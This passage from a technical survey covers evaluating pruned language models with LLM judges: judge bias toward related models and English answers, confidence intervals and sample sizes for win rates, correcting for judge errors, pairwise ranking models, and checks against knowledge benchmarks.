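| The model whose answers had trained the data's author | 19.3% to 22.3% |
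| A close relative, such as GPT-4 Turbo for data from GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo for data from GPT-4o | 2.8% |

In each of three model families, the smallest student had the highest score. These students had 1 to 3 billion parameters, about the size of most of the pruned models discussed here. Li and colleagues suggest that small models may learn mostly surface features, such as format, from their teachers. Leakage also grew with the share of the training data that came from the judge, with no safe threshold.

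Judges mostly failed to identify their own students' answers, although a small classifier trained for the task did so with 82.4% accuracy. Rewriting the answers to remove the teacher's style reduced the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style seems to account for about half of the bias. *Beyond the Surface*, a 2025 study of self-preference, likewise found that response style and the judge's later training both affect the bias.

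### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge may also favour a model with which it has no training link. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models to difficult questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. They measured how similarly each judge and model behaved on multiple-choice versions of the same questions:

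similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option. Chance agreement is the same probability for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. A score above zero means the two models share more answers, including wrong ones, than their accuracy explains.

Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, at 51% against 41%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

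Part of this favouritism may be ordinary error. A judge that has learned something false will mark the same false answer correct however it is written, so removing stylistic cues wouldn't help. Goel and colleagues didn't test pairwise choices, where the judge sees a second answer that may reveal the mistake.

A pruned model probably shares many mistakes with its parent, so the parent and its close relatives are poor judges of it. The risk of bias should be smaller with a current frontier judge, because it wouldn't make most of the mistakes that a small pruned model makes.

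### ShareGPT answers with GPT-4 as the judge

Xia and colleagues tuned both models in each comparison on ShareGPT answers, which came from ChatGPT, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The tuning therefore taught both models to imitate ChatGPT, which is related to the judge. Neither model gains an advantage if both imitate it equally well, but if one imitates it better, the judge may favour that model for its style as well as its quality.

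The earlier formula for position bias can also estimate this effect if b is the advantage a model gets from sounding more like ChatGPT. With answers of equal quality and b = 0.2, that model wins 55% of comparisons. The closest of the four Sheared LLaMA results was 54.3%, so a small difference in how well the models imitate ChatGPT could account for it.

The result is still informative, because a less damaged model probably learns any tuning data better, which makes good imitation partly a sign of quality. In that case the judge's bias would exaggerate a real lead rather than create a false one. The teacher and judge were also different models, and ShareGPT's answers probably came mostly from GPT-3.5. This setup is closer to the 2.8% case than to the 23.6% one, and even those scores come from students with different teachers.

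A judge's bias towards text related to its own is less certain to cancel out when the models compared are built on newer base models. If one developer put ChatGPT's answers into its pre-training data and the other didn't, the first model has already been trained on more text in that style before the shared tuning begins.

The bias doesn't cancel when only one of the models was distilled from a relative of the judge. Suppose a researcher prunes a Qwen3 model, retrains it on the original model's answers, and compares it with a Llama model of the same size. A Qwen judge might favour the pruned model for three reasons: it belongs to the same family, it was trained on a Qwen model's answers, and it may make the same mistakes as the judge. Tuning both models on neutral data afterwards would dilute the original model's style, but the data-mixing results suggest that some bias would remain.

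An OpenAI model wrote the answers in Alpaca, a dataset used to fine-tune pruned models to recover lost performance. A GPT judge may therefore favour a pruned model fine-tuned on Alpaca over a rival that was not trained on it.

### Language bias

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on 11,478 questions in 15 languages. Each judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. When both answers were in the same language, judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some did little better than guessing. The gaps were larger in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering.

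When the question and only one of the two answers were in English, most judges tended to favour the English answer, despite instructions to ignore language. When the question was in another language, the favoured language varied by judge. Predictability explained only part of the bias. The correlation between perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, and language still affected the judges' preferences at equal perplexity, especially for languages with little training text.

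Differences in a judge's accuracy between languages matter if pruning harms some languages more than others, as it might when the recovery data is mostly English. A judge's errors pull the win rate towards 50%, so a judge that is less accurate in Swahili hides more of the damage there. If a pruned model gives the better answer to 40% of Swahili prompts, a judge that is right 90% of the time would give it a win rate of 42%, but one that is right only 60% of the time would give it 48%. A pruned model may also start answering Swahili questions in English, which a user could find useless but some judges would reward. Researchers should report a separate win rate for each language, count answers in the wrong language, and have fluent speakers check a sample.

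### Checks for related judges

The simplest check is to repeat the comparison with judges from families unrelated to either model or to the tuning data. Several judges from one family don't count as independent. Awuni and colleagues also advise against letting one contestant's family dominate a panel. In their data, replacing a balanced panel with one that included a judge from a contestant's family changed 18.5% of outcomes, though unstable verdicts probably caused some of the changes.

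A second check is to tune fresh copies of both models on answers from another source, such as the human-written collections OASST and LIMA. Using both checks together can separate leakage from ordinary differences between judges or datasets. These win rates for a pruned model are invented:

| Tuning answers from | GPT judge | Unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58% | 54% |
| People | 55% | 55% |

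After tuning on ChatGPT's answers, the GPT judge is 4 points more favourable to the pruned model than the other judge is, but after tuning on human answers it is no more favourable. The 4-point difference is probably due to leakage. The pruned model still wins with both judges and both sets of tuning data, so its lead doesn't depend on which judge is used.

Telling the judge to be impartial does little to reduce its bias towards related models. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on answers from models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, with GPT-4 as the judge and human labels as the standard. They measured how much more often the judge erred in favour of related models than against them. This gap was 18.3 points with a warning in the prompt and 17.8 without one. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

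Finally, a report should include a table of who trained on whose output. This one covers four models from earlier sections.

| Model | Learned from | Related judges |
|---|---|---|
| Sheared LLaMA, tuned | LLaMA2-7B (parent), ChatGPT (tuning answers) | Meta, OpenAI |
| Pythia-1.4B, tuned as its rival | ChatGPT (tuning answers) | OpenAI |
| Qwen3-8B, pruned by Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B (parent and author of the recovery answers) | Alibaba |
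| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, pruned and repaired on Alpaca | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (parent), Gemma 3 12B (teacher), an OpenAI model (Alpaca's answers) | Meta, Google, OpenAI |

A judge from Anthropic or Alibaba would be better for the last model. Such a table can still miss links, because most developers don't disclose all their training data.

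## Computing the win rate and its uncertainty

Suppose a judge has compared a pruned model with its rival on 1,000 prompts, and the pruned model's win rate is 55.4%. This is the average from the earlier illustration of judging in both orders, and it happens to match DRPruning's headline figure. Another 1,000 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different result, so before claiming that the pruned model is better, the researcher has to work out how far chance could have moved the win rate from 50%.

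### The standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured win rate and the one that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger pool and calculates

standard error = √(variance of the scores / number of prompts)

With one verdict per prompt and no ties, each score is 1 or 0 and the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the win rate. Here the standard error is

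√(0.554 × 0.446 / 1,000) = 0.0157

or 1.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives 55.4% ± 3.1, or 52.3% to 58.5%. If researchers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true win rate. This one excludes 50%, so the choice of prompts alone is an unlikely explanation for the lead.

Judging both orders changes the variance. In the earlier illustration, 46% of the pairs had conflicting verdicts and counted as half a win, and the pruned model won 60% of the rest. So 32.4% of the prompts score 1, 46% score ½ and 21.6% score 0. The halves lie close to the average, so the scores vary less. If c is the conflict rate,

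variance = p(1 − p) − c/4 = 0.247 − 0.115 = 0.132

The standard error falls to 1.15 points and the interval to ±2.3.

Treating the 2,000 verdicts from both orders as independent trials would be a mistake, because the two verdicts on each prompt compare the same two answers. The mistake has little effect in this example, where it gives ±2.2, but only because the two verdicts conflict 46% of the time, close to the 49% expected if they were unrelated. A more consistent judge mostly repeats its first verdict when the order changes, so the second verdict adds little information.

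| Conflict rate | Correct interval | Interval from counting 2,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | ±2.3 | ±2.2 |
| 20% | ±2.8 | ±2.2 |
| 5% | ±3.0 | ±2.2 |

Conflicts shrink the lead as well as the interval, so the narrow interval in the top row is no reason to prefer an inconsistent judge. If the judge had been consistent on every pair and the pruned model had still won 60%, the lead would be 10 points with an interval of ±3.0. The win rate would then be 6.5 standard errors above 50%, compared with 4.7 in the example.

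These formulas can supply error bars for published results that lack them. A win rate from 1,000 prompts has an interval of at most ±3.1 percentage points, whatever the conflict rate. The lower end of the interval is therefore at least 51.2% for the closest Sheared LLaMA result (54.3%) and about 50.6% for DRPruning's closest (53.7%). Both leads are larger than the choice of prompts would easily explain, though DRPruning's only barely.

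Prompts that come in groups, like the two orders, should not be treated as independent. Miller describes a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while treating each question and its translations as one group gave 1.62. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, so it provides 80 independent units, not 160. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that handles such groups.

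Sometimes a researcher has compared two pruned models with a common reference and not with each other. The difference between their win rates has the standard error

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompts. Suppose the models win 44% and 40% of 1,000 comparisons with the reference. If the researcher ignores the shared prompts, the interval on the 4-point difference is ±4.3, so the lead could be chance. With a correlation of 0.5, the correct interval is ±3.1 and the lead is significant.

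### How many prompts are enough

With 80 prompts, one verdict per prompt, and a win rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±11 points, so the test can detect a much better model but not a slightly better one.

Researchers can choose the number of prompts in advance by deciding on the smallest lead they want to detect and the power, which is the chance of detecting it if it exists. For 80% power,

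prompts needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / (true win rate − 0.5)²

To tell 52% from 50% with single verdicts takes 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0004 = 4,900 prompts.

| True win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 200 |

Detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many prompts. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are enough to distinguish a true win rate of 55% from 50%, and Arena-Hard's 500 are enough for about 56%. With MT-Bench's 80 questions, the true win rate would have to be at least about 66%.

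If each prompt is judged in both orders and the two verdicts conflict 46% of the time, distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% takes about 2,600 prompts, or 5,300 judgments. That is fewer prompts than judging in one order would need, but not fewer judgments. With a consistent judge, using both orders reduces the number of prompts only slightly and nearly doubles the number of judgments, so the main reason to do it is to control for position bias.

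Repeating each judgment is another way to reduce noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a majority of 11 repeated verdicts was needed to match the majority of 50 verdicts 95% of the time, and the paper recommends at least ten repeats per question. That makes sense for anyone who needs the right verdict on each question. For a win rate, it is usually better to add prompts. With K verdicts per prompt and n prompts,

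variance of the win rate = (variance between prompts + noise in one verdict / K) / n

Suppose noise contributes 0.11 to the total variance of 0.247, roughly what the flip rates in that study imply. Collecting 11 verdicts on each of 1,000 prompts would narrow the interval from ±3.1 to ±2.4 percentage points, while judging 11,000 different prompts once each would narrow it to ±0.9. The extra prompts require extra answers, but small pruned models can generate them with little compute.

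Miller advises against lowering the models' temperature just to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, a temperature of 0 removes the randomness in each answer but triples the variance between questions. The total variance stays the same, and collecting more answers per question can no longer reduce it.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by simulation. It takes four steps:

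1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from the 1,000 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the win rate on the drawn prompts.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 win rates and take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

For the example with both orders, the bootstrap would give about 53.1% to 57.7%, the same as the formula. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. It is useful for figures with no simple formula, such as a length-controlled win rate, for which the researcher has to refit the regression to each set of drawn prompts.

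Each prompt drawn must keep all its data, including the verdicts in both orders and any repeated answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with paraphrases, drawing each question together with all its rewordings. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to the example, the true margin would be between ±3.8 and ±5.6, and the interval with the wider margin would include 50%.

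### What the interval leaves out

A bootstrap over prompts keeps the two tuned models, the judge and the source of the prompts fixed, so the interval doesn't measure how much the win rate would vary if any of them were different.

To see the effect of the tuning seed, suppose the researcher tunes both models four more times with new seeds and repeats the comparison on the same prompts. In this invented example, the five win rates are 55.4%, 51.2%, 57.0%, 49.1% and 53.3%. Their average is 53.2% and their standard deviation is 3.2 points, so the standard error is 3.2 / √5 = 1.4 points. With only five runs, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, which gives 49.3% to 57.1%.

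The first run alone seemed to show a clear win, but the five runs together don't. Their interval would be wider still for new prompts, since all five runs used the same ones. Someone choosing between two finished models can ignore the seed, but it matters for a claim that one pruning method beats another, because people who use the method will tune their own models.

If each model writes one answer per prompt, the confidence interval for the win rate already includes the randomness of sampling answers, because chance differences between answers add to the spread of the scores. The interval doesn't cover a change of temperature or maximum length, which would affect all the answers at once. Researchers who collect several answers per prompt should average the scores for each prompt before calculating the standard error.

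The interval applies only to requests from the same source as the prompt set. A narrow interval on AlpacaEval's short questions doesn't show which model would win on WildBench's long ones. Testing that requires a second prompt set, because a larger sample from AlpacaEval would still come from the same source.

The choice of judge may matter most. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems. Chatbot Arena users had already voted on these pairs. The human votes showed a statistically significant winner for 23 pairs of systems, and the table gives each judge's results on those 23 pairs. It also gives Kendall's τ between the judge's ranking of the nine systems and the human ranking.

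| Judge | τ with human ranking | Significant results | Significant results that matched people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |

Half of GPT-6 Luna's statistically significant results favored a different system than the human votes did. More verdicts would not have helped much, because a larger sample only narrows the interval around the judge's own preference. But human votes are a limited standard, since the two larger Claude models' lower agreement with voters, compared with the smaller one's, may reflect different preferences rather than worse judgment.

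Han and Kim also tested whether adding a second judge from another company makes a result more reliable. When they required Haiku or Flash-Lite to agree with Luna, seven of the eight remaining results were right, but 15 of the 23 pairs had no result. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree with each other changed nothing, because both were wrong about the same pair. Researchers who use several judges should report a win rate for each, so that readers can see how much the judges differ.

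The interval also doesn't account for how the judge prompt is worded. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If human preference is the standard, a researcher can estimate how often the judge departs from it and correct the win rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula developed for imperfect medical tests. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge picks the pruned model's answer when people prefer it, and q₀ the probability that it picks the rival's answer when people prefer that one. Then

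observed win rate = true win rate × q₁ + (1 − true win rate) × (1 − q₀)

Solving for the true win rate gives

true win rate = (observed win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time in each direction, the observed 55.4% implies

(0.554 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.59

or 59%. The correction makes the lead larger because random errors had pulled it towards 50%. It also divides the standard error by 0.6, so the interval for single verdicts grows from ±3.1 to ±5.1, and the evidence that the pruned model is better stays exactly as strong as before.

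That calculation treats the 80% as known. In practice, the researcher estimates it by having people label some of the pairs, and this adds uncertainty. With m₁ labelled pairs in which people preferred the pruned model's answer and m₀ in which they preferred the rival's,

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed win rate and θ the corrected one.

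| Source of the 80% | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| Known exactly | 59% ± 5.1 |
| 500 labelled pairs for each direction | 59% ± 6.6 |
| 100 labelled pairs for each direction | 59% ± 10.7 |

With 100 labels for each direction, the interval runs from 48% to 70% and no longer excludes a tie. Judging an unlimited number of prompts would only narrow it to ±9.4 points. Lee and colleagues' correction of the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena removed most of the bias, but the average intervals were between ±9 and ±13 points.

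The uncertainty is so large because a difference between the two error rates can reverse the result. Suppose the judge picks the pruned model's answer 90% of the time when people prefer it, and the rival's answer 70% of the time when people prefer that one. The average is still 80%, but the corrected win rate is (0.554 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 42%. A single agreement figure, such as "the judge agrees with people 80% of the time", is therefore not enough to correct the win rate.

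Borrowing error rates from another comparison is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well judges could tell right answers from wrong ones, using

J = q₀ + q₁ − 1

which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from one small model and 0.09 for answers from another. Applying one model's error rates to both turned a real lead into an apparently certain deficit. A small J makes this worse, because the formula divides by J and so magnifies any mismatch. These judges marked single answers, but the same reasoning applies to pairs. The human labels should come from the two models in the comparison, and a bootstrap should draw the labelled pairs and the test prompts separately.

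Collecting more verdicts doesn't replace human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparison data alone can't separate an answer's quality from a judge's bias toward its presentation. Separating them requires some trusted labels, an assumption, or an experiment that presents the same content in different ways.

### Bayesian calibration

Bayesian calibration represents each uncertain quantity as a range of plausible values. In *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) draw random values for q₀, q₁ and the observed win rate from the ranges that the data support, and put them into the correction formula. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results measures the uncertainty in the true win rate.

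If the judge was right on 80 of 100 labelled pairs in each direction, this method gives roughly a 95% chance that the pruned model's true win rate is above 50%. That is easier to interpret than an interval that barely includes 50%. The method can also use prior knowledge about a judge and combine several judges.

A second method from Gao and colleagues can work without human labels. It infers each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among several judges, assuming that they make mistakes independently. This assumption is doubtful. In Han and Kim's study, three judges from different companies all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Some of those cases may be careless human votes rather than shared mistakes by the judges.

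Without human labels, the method reduced the average error in the win rate from 16.7 points to 12.3 on a set of summaries, but increased it from 7.9 to 13.2 on a set of stories and from 16.2 to 18.8 on MT-Bench. Both methods were generally more accurate than the raw win rate once people had labelled about 30% of the pairs in the same comparison, or about 300 pairs for 1,000 prompts.

### How much human labelling a judge can save

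With 200 human labels, a researcher could skip the judge and count which model people preferred. If people preferred the pruned model in 59% of the 200 pairs, the interval would be ±6.8 points, much narrower than the ±10.7 from using about the same number of labels to correct the judge. Lee and colleagues prove that, for evenly matched models and many labels, their correction is more precise than direct counting only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time in each direction. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this threshold, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which is easier.

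Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the labels. It starts from the judge's win rate on the unlabelled prompts and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's win rate on unlabelled prompts + (human win rate − judge's win rate) on labelled prompts

Suppose people label 200 of the 1,000 pairs. On those 200, the pruned model's win rate is 59.0% according to people and 55.5% according to the judge, a difference of 3.5 points. On the other 800, the judge gives it a win rate of 55.4%. Adding the difference to this rate gives an estimate of 55.4 + 3.5 = 58.9%.

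With a judge that is right 80% of the time, this estimate has an interval of ±7.1, slightly wider than the interval from the human labels alone. To narrow it, the researcher can average this estimate with the plain human win rate, using the weights that minimise the variance. Here the best weights are nearly equal, and they narrow the interval to ±5.8. If the researcher knows the best weights, this combination is never less precise than the labels alone. The labelled pairs should be a random sample of the test, because a sample with unusually many wins for one model would bias the estimate.

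Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what any such method can save. A judge can make a set of human labels worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. The limit holds for every unbiased method that uses only randomly sampled verdicts and labels, however many verdicts it uses. For two evenly matched models and a judge with accuracy q in each direction, ρ is 2q − 1.

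| Judge's accuracy in each direction | Most that 200 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 70% | 240 |
| 80% | 310 |
| 90% | 560 |
| 95% | 1,050 |

The paper's best-known result is that a judge can at most double the effective number of labels if it agrees with the truth no more often than the tested model succeeds, as when a new model is better than its judge. This condition doesn't hold in the example, where the judge agrees with people 80% of the time and the pruned model wins 59%, but the general formula still limits the increase to a factor of only about 1.5.

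A strong judge can save more human labels when the models it evaluates are weak. When Dorner and colleagues used leading models to grade Llama-2-7B's answers on MMLU, the limit on this saving rose above a factor of two. With GPT-4 judging MT-Bench answers against expert preferences, the limit stayed below two for all six models. Comparisons of pruned models on open-ended requests are more like MT-Bench, so a researcher who needs 1,000 human labels for a precise answer will probably still need several hundred with a judge.

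### Comparing more than two models

A researcher with several pruned models and rivals needs a way to combine the results of many matches. The Bradley–Terry model gives each model a strength β and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B)))

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely, usually counting a tie as half a win for each side. The matches have to link all the models, directly or through other models. A model that never loses would get an infinite strength, so Han and Kim added half an artificial win for each model in every pair.

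The Elo scale, familiar from chess, expresses the same strengths in larger numbers:

Elo difference = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A win rate of 55.4% corresponds to an Elo difference of 400 × log₁₀(0.554 / 0.446), or about 38 points. The interval of 53.1% to 57.7% corresponds to roughly 22 to 54 points.

The model also predicts the results of matches nobody has played. If A beats B 55.4% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A leads B by 38 points and B leads C by 70. A should then lead C by 108 points and win 65% of their comparisons. To find the uncertainty, a researcher can draw prompts as before, keep all the matches on each prompt together, and fit the strengths again for every draw.

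### Circular preferences

The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a single score, but a judge's preferences may not fit any single ranking. On a given prompt, the judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen if its choice depends on accuracy in one pair and clarity in another.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval. In four groups of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular on 4% to 8% of prompts, with the most cycles when all three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were circular on 21% to 23%. Choosing at random for each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance. Position bias caused many, but not all, of the cycles.

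Later judges still produce cycles. On questions that need long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), previous studies consistently found that cycles are common and that weaker judges produce more of them. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are expected when the options are nearly equal, as pruned models of the same size often are.

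Most cycles on individual prompts disappear when the results are averaged. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models, showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders, and found no three models whose overall win rates formed a cycle. The win rates still didn't fit a single scale perfectly. GPT-4-Turbo drew with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

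Small mismatches like this can change a ranking that relies on one reference model. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the reference, two of the resulting rankings put, on average, only 61% of the models in the same place. When they compared every pair of models and fitted Bradley–Terry strengths, the correlation with the human ranking rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, with length control in both cases.

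Comparing every pair of models is more effective than changing the judge prompt, and takes only six pairings for four pruned models. Among the prompt changes, a checklist slightly reduced the number of cycles, while asking for reasoning or allowing ties increased it.

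## Checking win rates against other measures and human raters

An LLM judge can prefer the answers of a model that knows less. Researchers can look for this by giving the same models tests with checkable answers. However, most studies that do so compress an instruction-tuned model and test it without further training. They measure the damage before further training can reduce it, so their results are only indirect evidence about pruned models that are tuned again before judging.

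### Judged scores, factual knowledge and perplexity

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, introduced LLM-KICK, a set of tests. They removed individual weights from Vicuna models and did no tuning afterwards. They counted a pruned model as matching its parent if it kept at least 95% of the parent's score.

Perplexity barely changed until 45% to 60% of the weights were removed. But when GPT-4 scored answers to MT-Bench's 80 questions, pruned versions of Vicuna-7B matched the parent only up to about 25% removal. The limit for short factual questions was similar, at 20% to 25%. When the prompt included documents to draw on, the pruned versions matched the parent up to about 40%, so they could still find answers in a text after they had lost the ability to recall them.

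In this study, the judge's results roughly matched those of the factual test, but perplexity did not reflect the damage. The 25% figure is approximate, because a 5% drop on 80 questions is hard to distinguish from chance. The pruned models also used fewer distinct tokens in their answers, a sign of repetition.

Jaiswal and colleagues also pruned Vicuna-13B until it had as many weights as Vicuna-7B. None of the three pruning methods matched the unpruned Vicuna-7B, which scored 46.7% on MMLU. The best method scored 46.3% and the worst 31.7%. Xia and colleagues' pruned models beat other models of the same size, but only after further training on 50 billion tokens.

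In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether the judge and the knowledge tests still agree when tuning comes after pruning. They removed half the weights of Llama-2-7B, a base model, in eight ways, then tuned each pruned model on the same large instruction dataset. For comparison, they tuned the base model first and then pruned it, with no further training. The figures below for pruned models are averages over the eight versions.

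| Model | GPT-4's MT-Bench score | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, not pruned | 5.93 | 48.8% | 57.7% |
| Tuned, then pruned | 3.00 | 32.7% | 40.1% |
| Pruned, then tuned | 5.14 | 39.5% | 38.2% |

When tuning was the last step, the models regained about 73% of the lost judge score but only 42% of the lost MMLU accuracy. They regained nothing on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The pruned and tuned models kept 87% of the unpruned model's judge score, but only 61% of its advantage over guessing on MMLU.

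The TruthfulQA averages are rough, because a trained classifier scored the answers and the models with pruning as the final step ranged from 29.7% to 57.5%. But none of the eight models with tuning as the final step scored above 42.0%. This experiment is the closest of the group to the usual judged comparison, and it shows that a judge's score can recover much more than knowledge does. That result fits the earlier finding that instruction-following is lost early and that light tuning can restore some of it.

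### Ability and closeness to the parent

A pruned model can be as accurate as its parent and still answer many questions differently. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, therefore separate measures of ability, such as accuracy and perplexity, from measures of distance from the original model. Their simplest distance measure is the share of flips:

flips = (answers that go from right to wrong + answers that go from wrong to right) / all questions

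Suppose the parent answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The pruned model gets 80 of those wrong but correctly answers 80 that the parent missed. Both models are 60% accurate, but 16% of the answers flipped. A change from one wrong answer to another doesn't count as a flip.

Dutta and colleagues mostly studied quantization, which stores weights with less precision, and did no tuning after compression. Accuracy on seven tests changed by at most about 2%, while up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. They also pruned Llama-2-13B, both by removing individual weights and by dropping its last layers. As they removed more, flips on MMLU rose steadily while accuracy changed little.

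The gains and losses nearly cancel out because a model is usually less confident in its wrong answers. On MMLU, the gap in probability between Llama-2-70B's two most probable options averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Compression shifts these probabilities slightly, which is more likely to change an answer when the gap is small. One compressed version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones, and some of the wrong answers became correct. The gains are therefore partly luck and don't show that the compressed model learned anything.

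A finer distance measure, KL divergence, compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token:

KL divergence = average over positions of the sum of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the parent's probability for a token and q the compressed model's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models always assign the same probabilities. On MMLU, this measure ranked compressed models almost exactly as flips did, with a correlation of 0.98. Flips are easier to interpret and need only the marked answers.

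Dutta and colleagues collected GPT-4's MT-Bench scores only for quantized models, and the scores tracked flips only for the larger ones. All six compressed versions of Llama-2-70B scored between 6.80 and 7.23, below the original's 7.43. But the version of Llama-2-13B that changed the most MMLU answers scored 6.86, above the original's 6.52. The researchers attribute this to noise in GPT-4's scoring, which is plausible because MT-Bench has only 80 questions. Flips indicate that a model's behaviour has changed, but they don't reliably predict what a judge will prefer.

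A pruned model's closeness to its parent matters most when it will replace the parent in a product that people have already tested. In a comparison between a pruned model and an unrelated one, ability matters, and flips between the two are of little use.

Tuning after pruning complicates the measure, because any training changes some answers. A researcher can get a baseline by tuning two copies of the parent with different seeds and counting the flips between them. If the two copies differ on 9% of questions and the tuned pruned model differs from a tuned parent on 16%, only the extra 7 percentage points are evidence that pruning had an effect.

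### Recognising an answer and producing it

Multiple-choice tests can miss a loss that a judge would notice. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B without retraining and tested it on questions in nine languages. Each question came with a passage containing the answer, so the questions tested reading rather than memory. They kept only the questions that the unpruned model could answer both in writing and as multiple choice.

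For 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali, the pruned model could still pick the right option but could no longer write the answer. In these cases, the first token of the correct answer was typically still the third or fourth most probable, so a model that always chooses the most probable token would not write it.

The pruned model could still produce many of the correct answers when sampled repeatedly. Pruning lowered the share of questions answered correctly from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always chose the most likely token, but the share with at least one correct answer in ten samples hardly changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. A single worked example in the prompt also cut the loss in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. Instruction tuning might help in a similar way, although Wen and colleagues didn't test it.

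The scoring probably exaggerates the loss, because an answer counted as correct only if it contained the reference text. To a question about when the Azores were discovered, the unpruned model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model "the 15th century". The second answer is vaguer but not false, and a judge might well accept it. Other ways of matching the text also showed a loss.

The pattern also depends on the model. Among Qwen3 models, only those with 8 and 14 billion parameters clearly lost more ability to write answers than to pick them. Smaller ones lost both abilities. But Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, showed a large gap between the two. A researcher therefore can't assume that a pruned model with 1 to 3 billion parameters still contains an answer it fails to write.

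A pruned model may have a low win rate because it has trouble producing answers that it could still recognise. Even so, the win rate is a better guide to what users will see than a test of recognition. Testing the same questions in both formats, with the model either writing an answer or choosing one, shows how much a different prompt or more tuning might recover.

### Losses that differ between abilities

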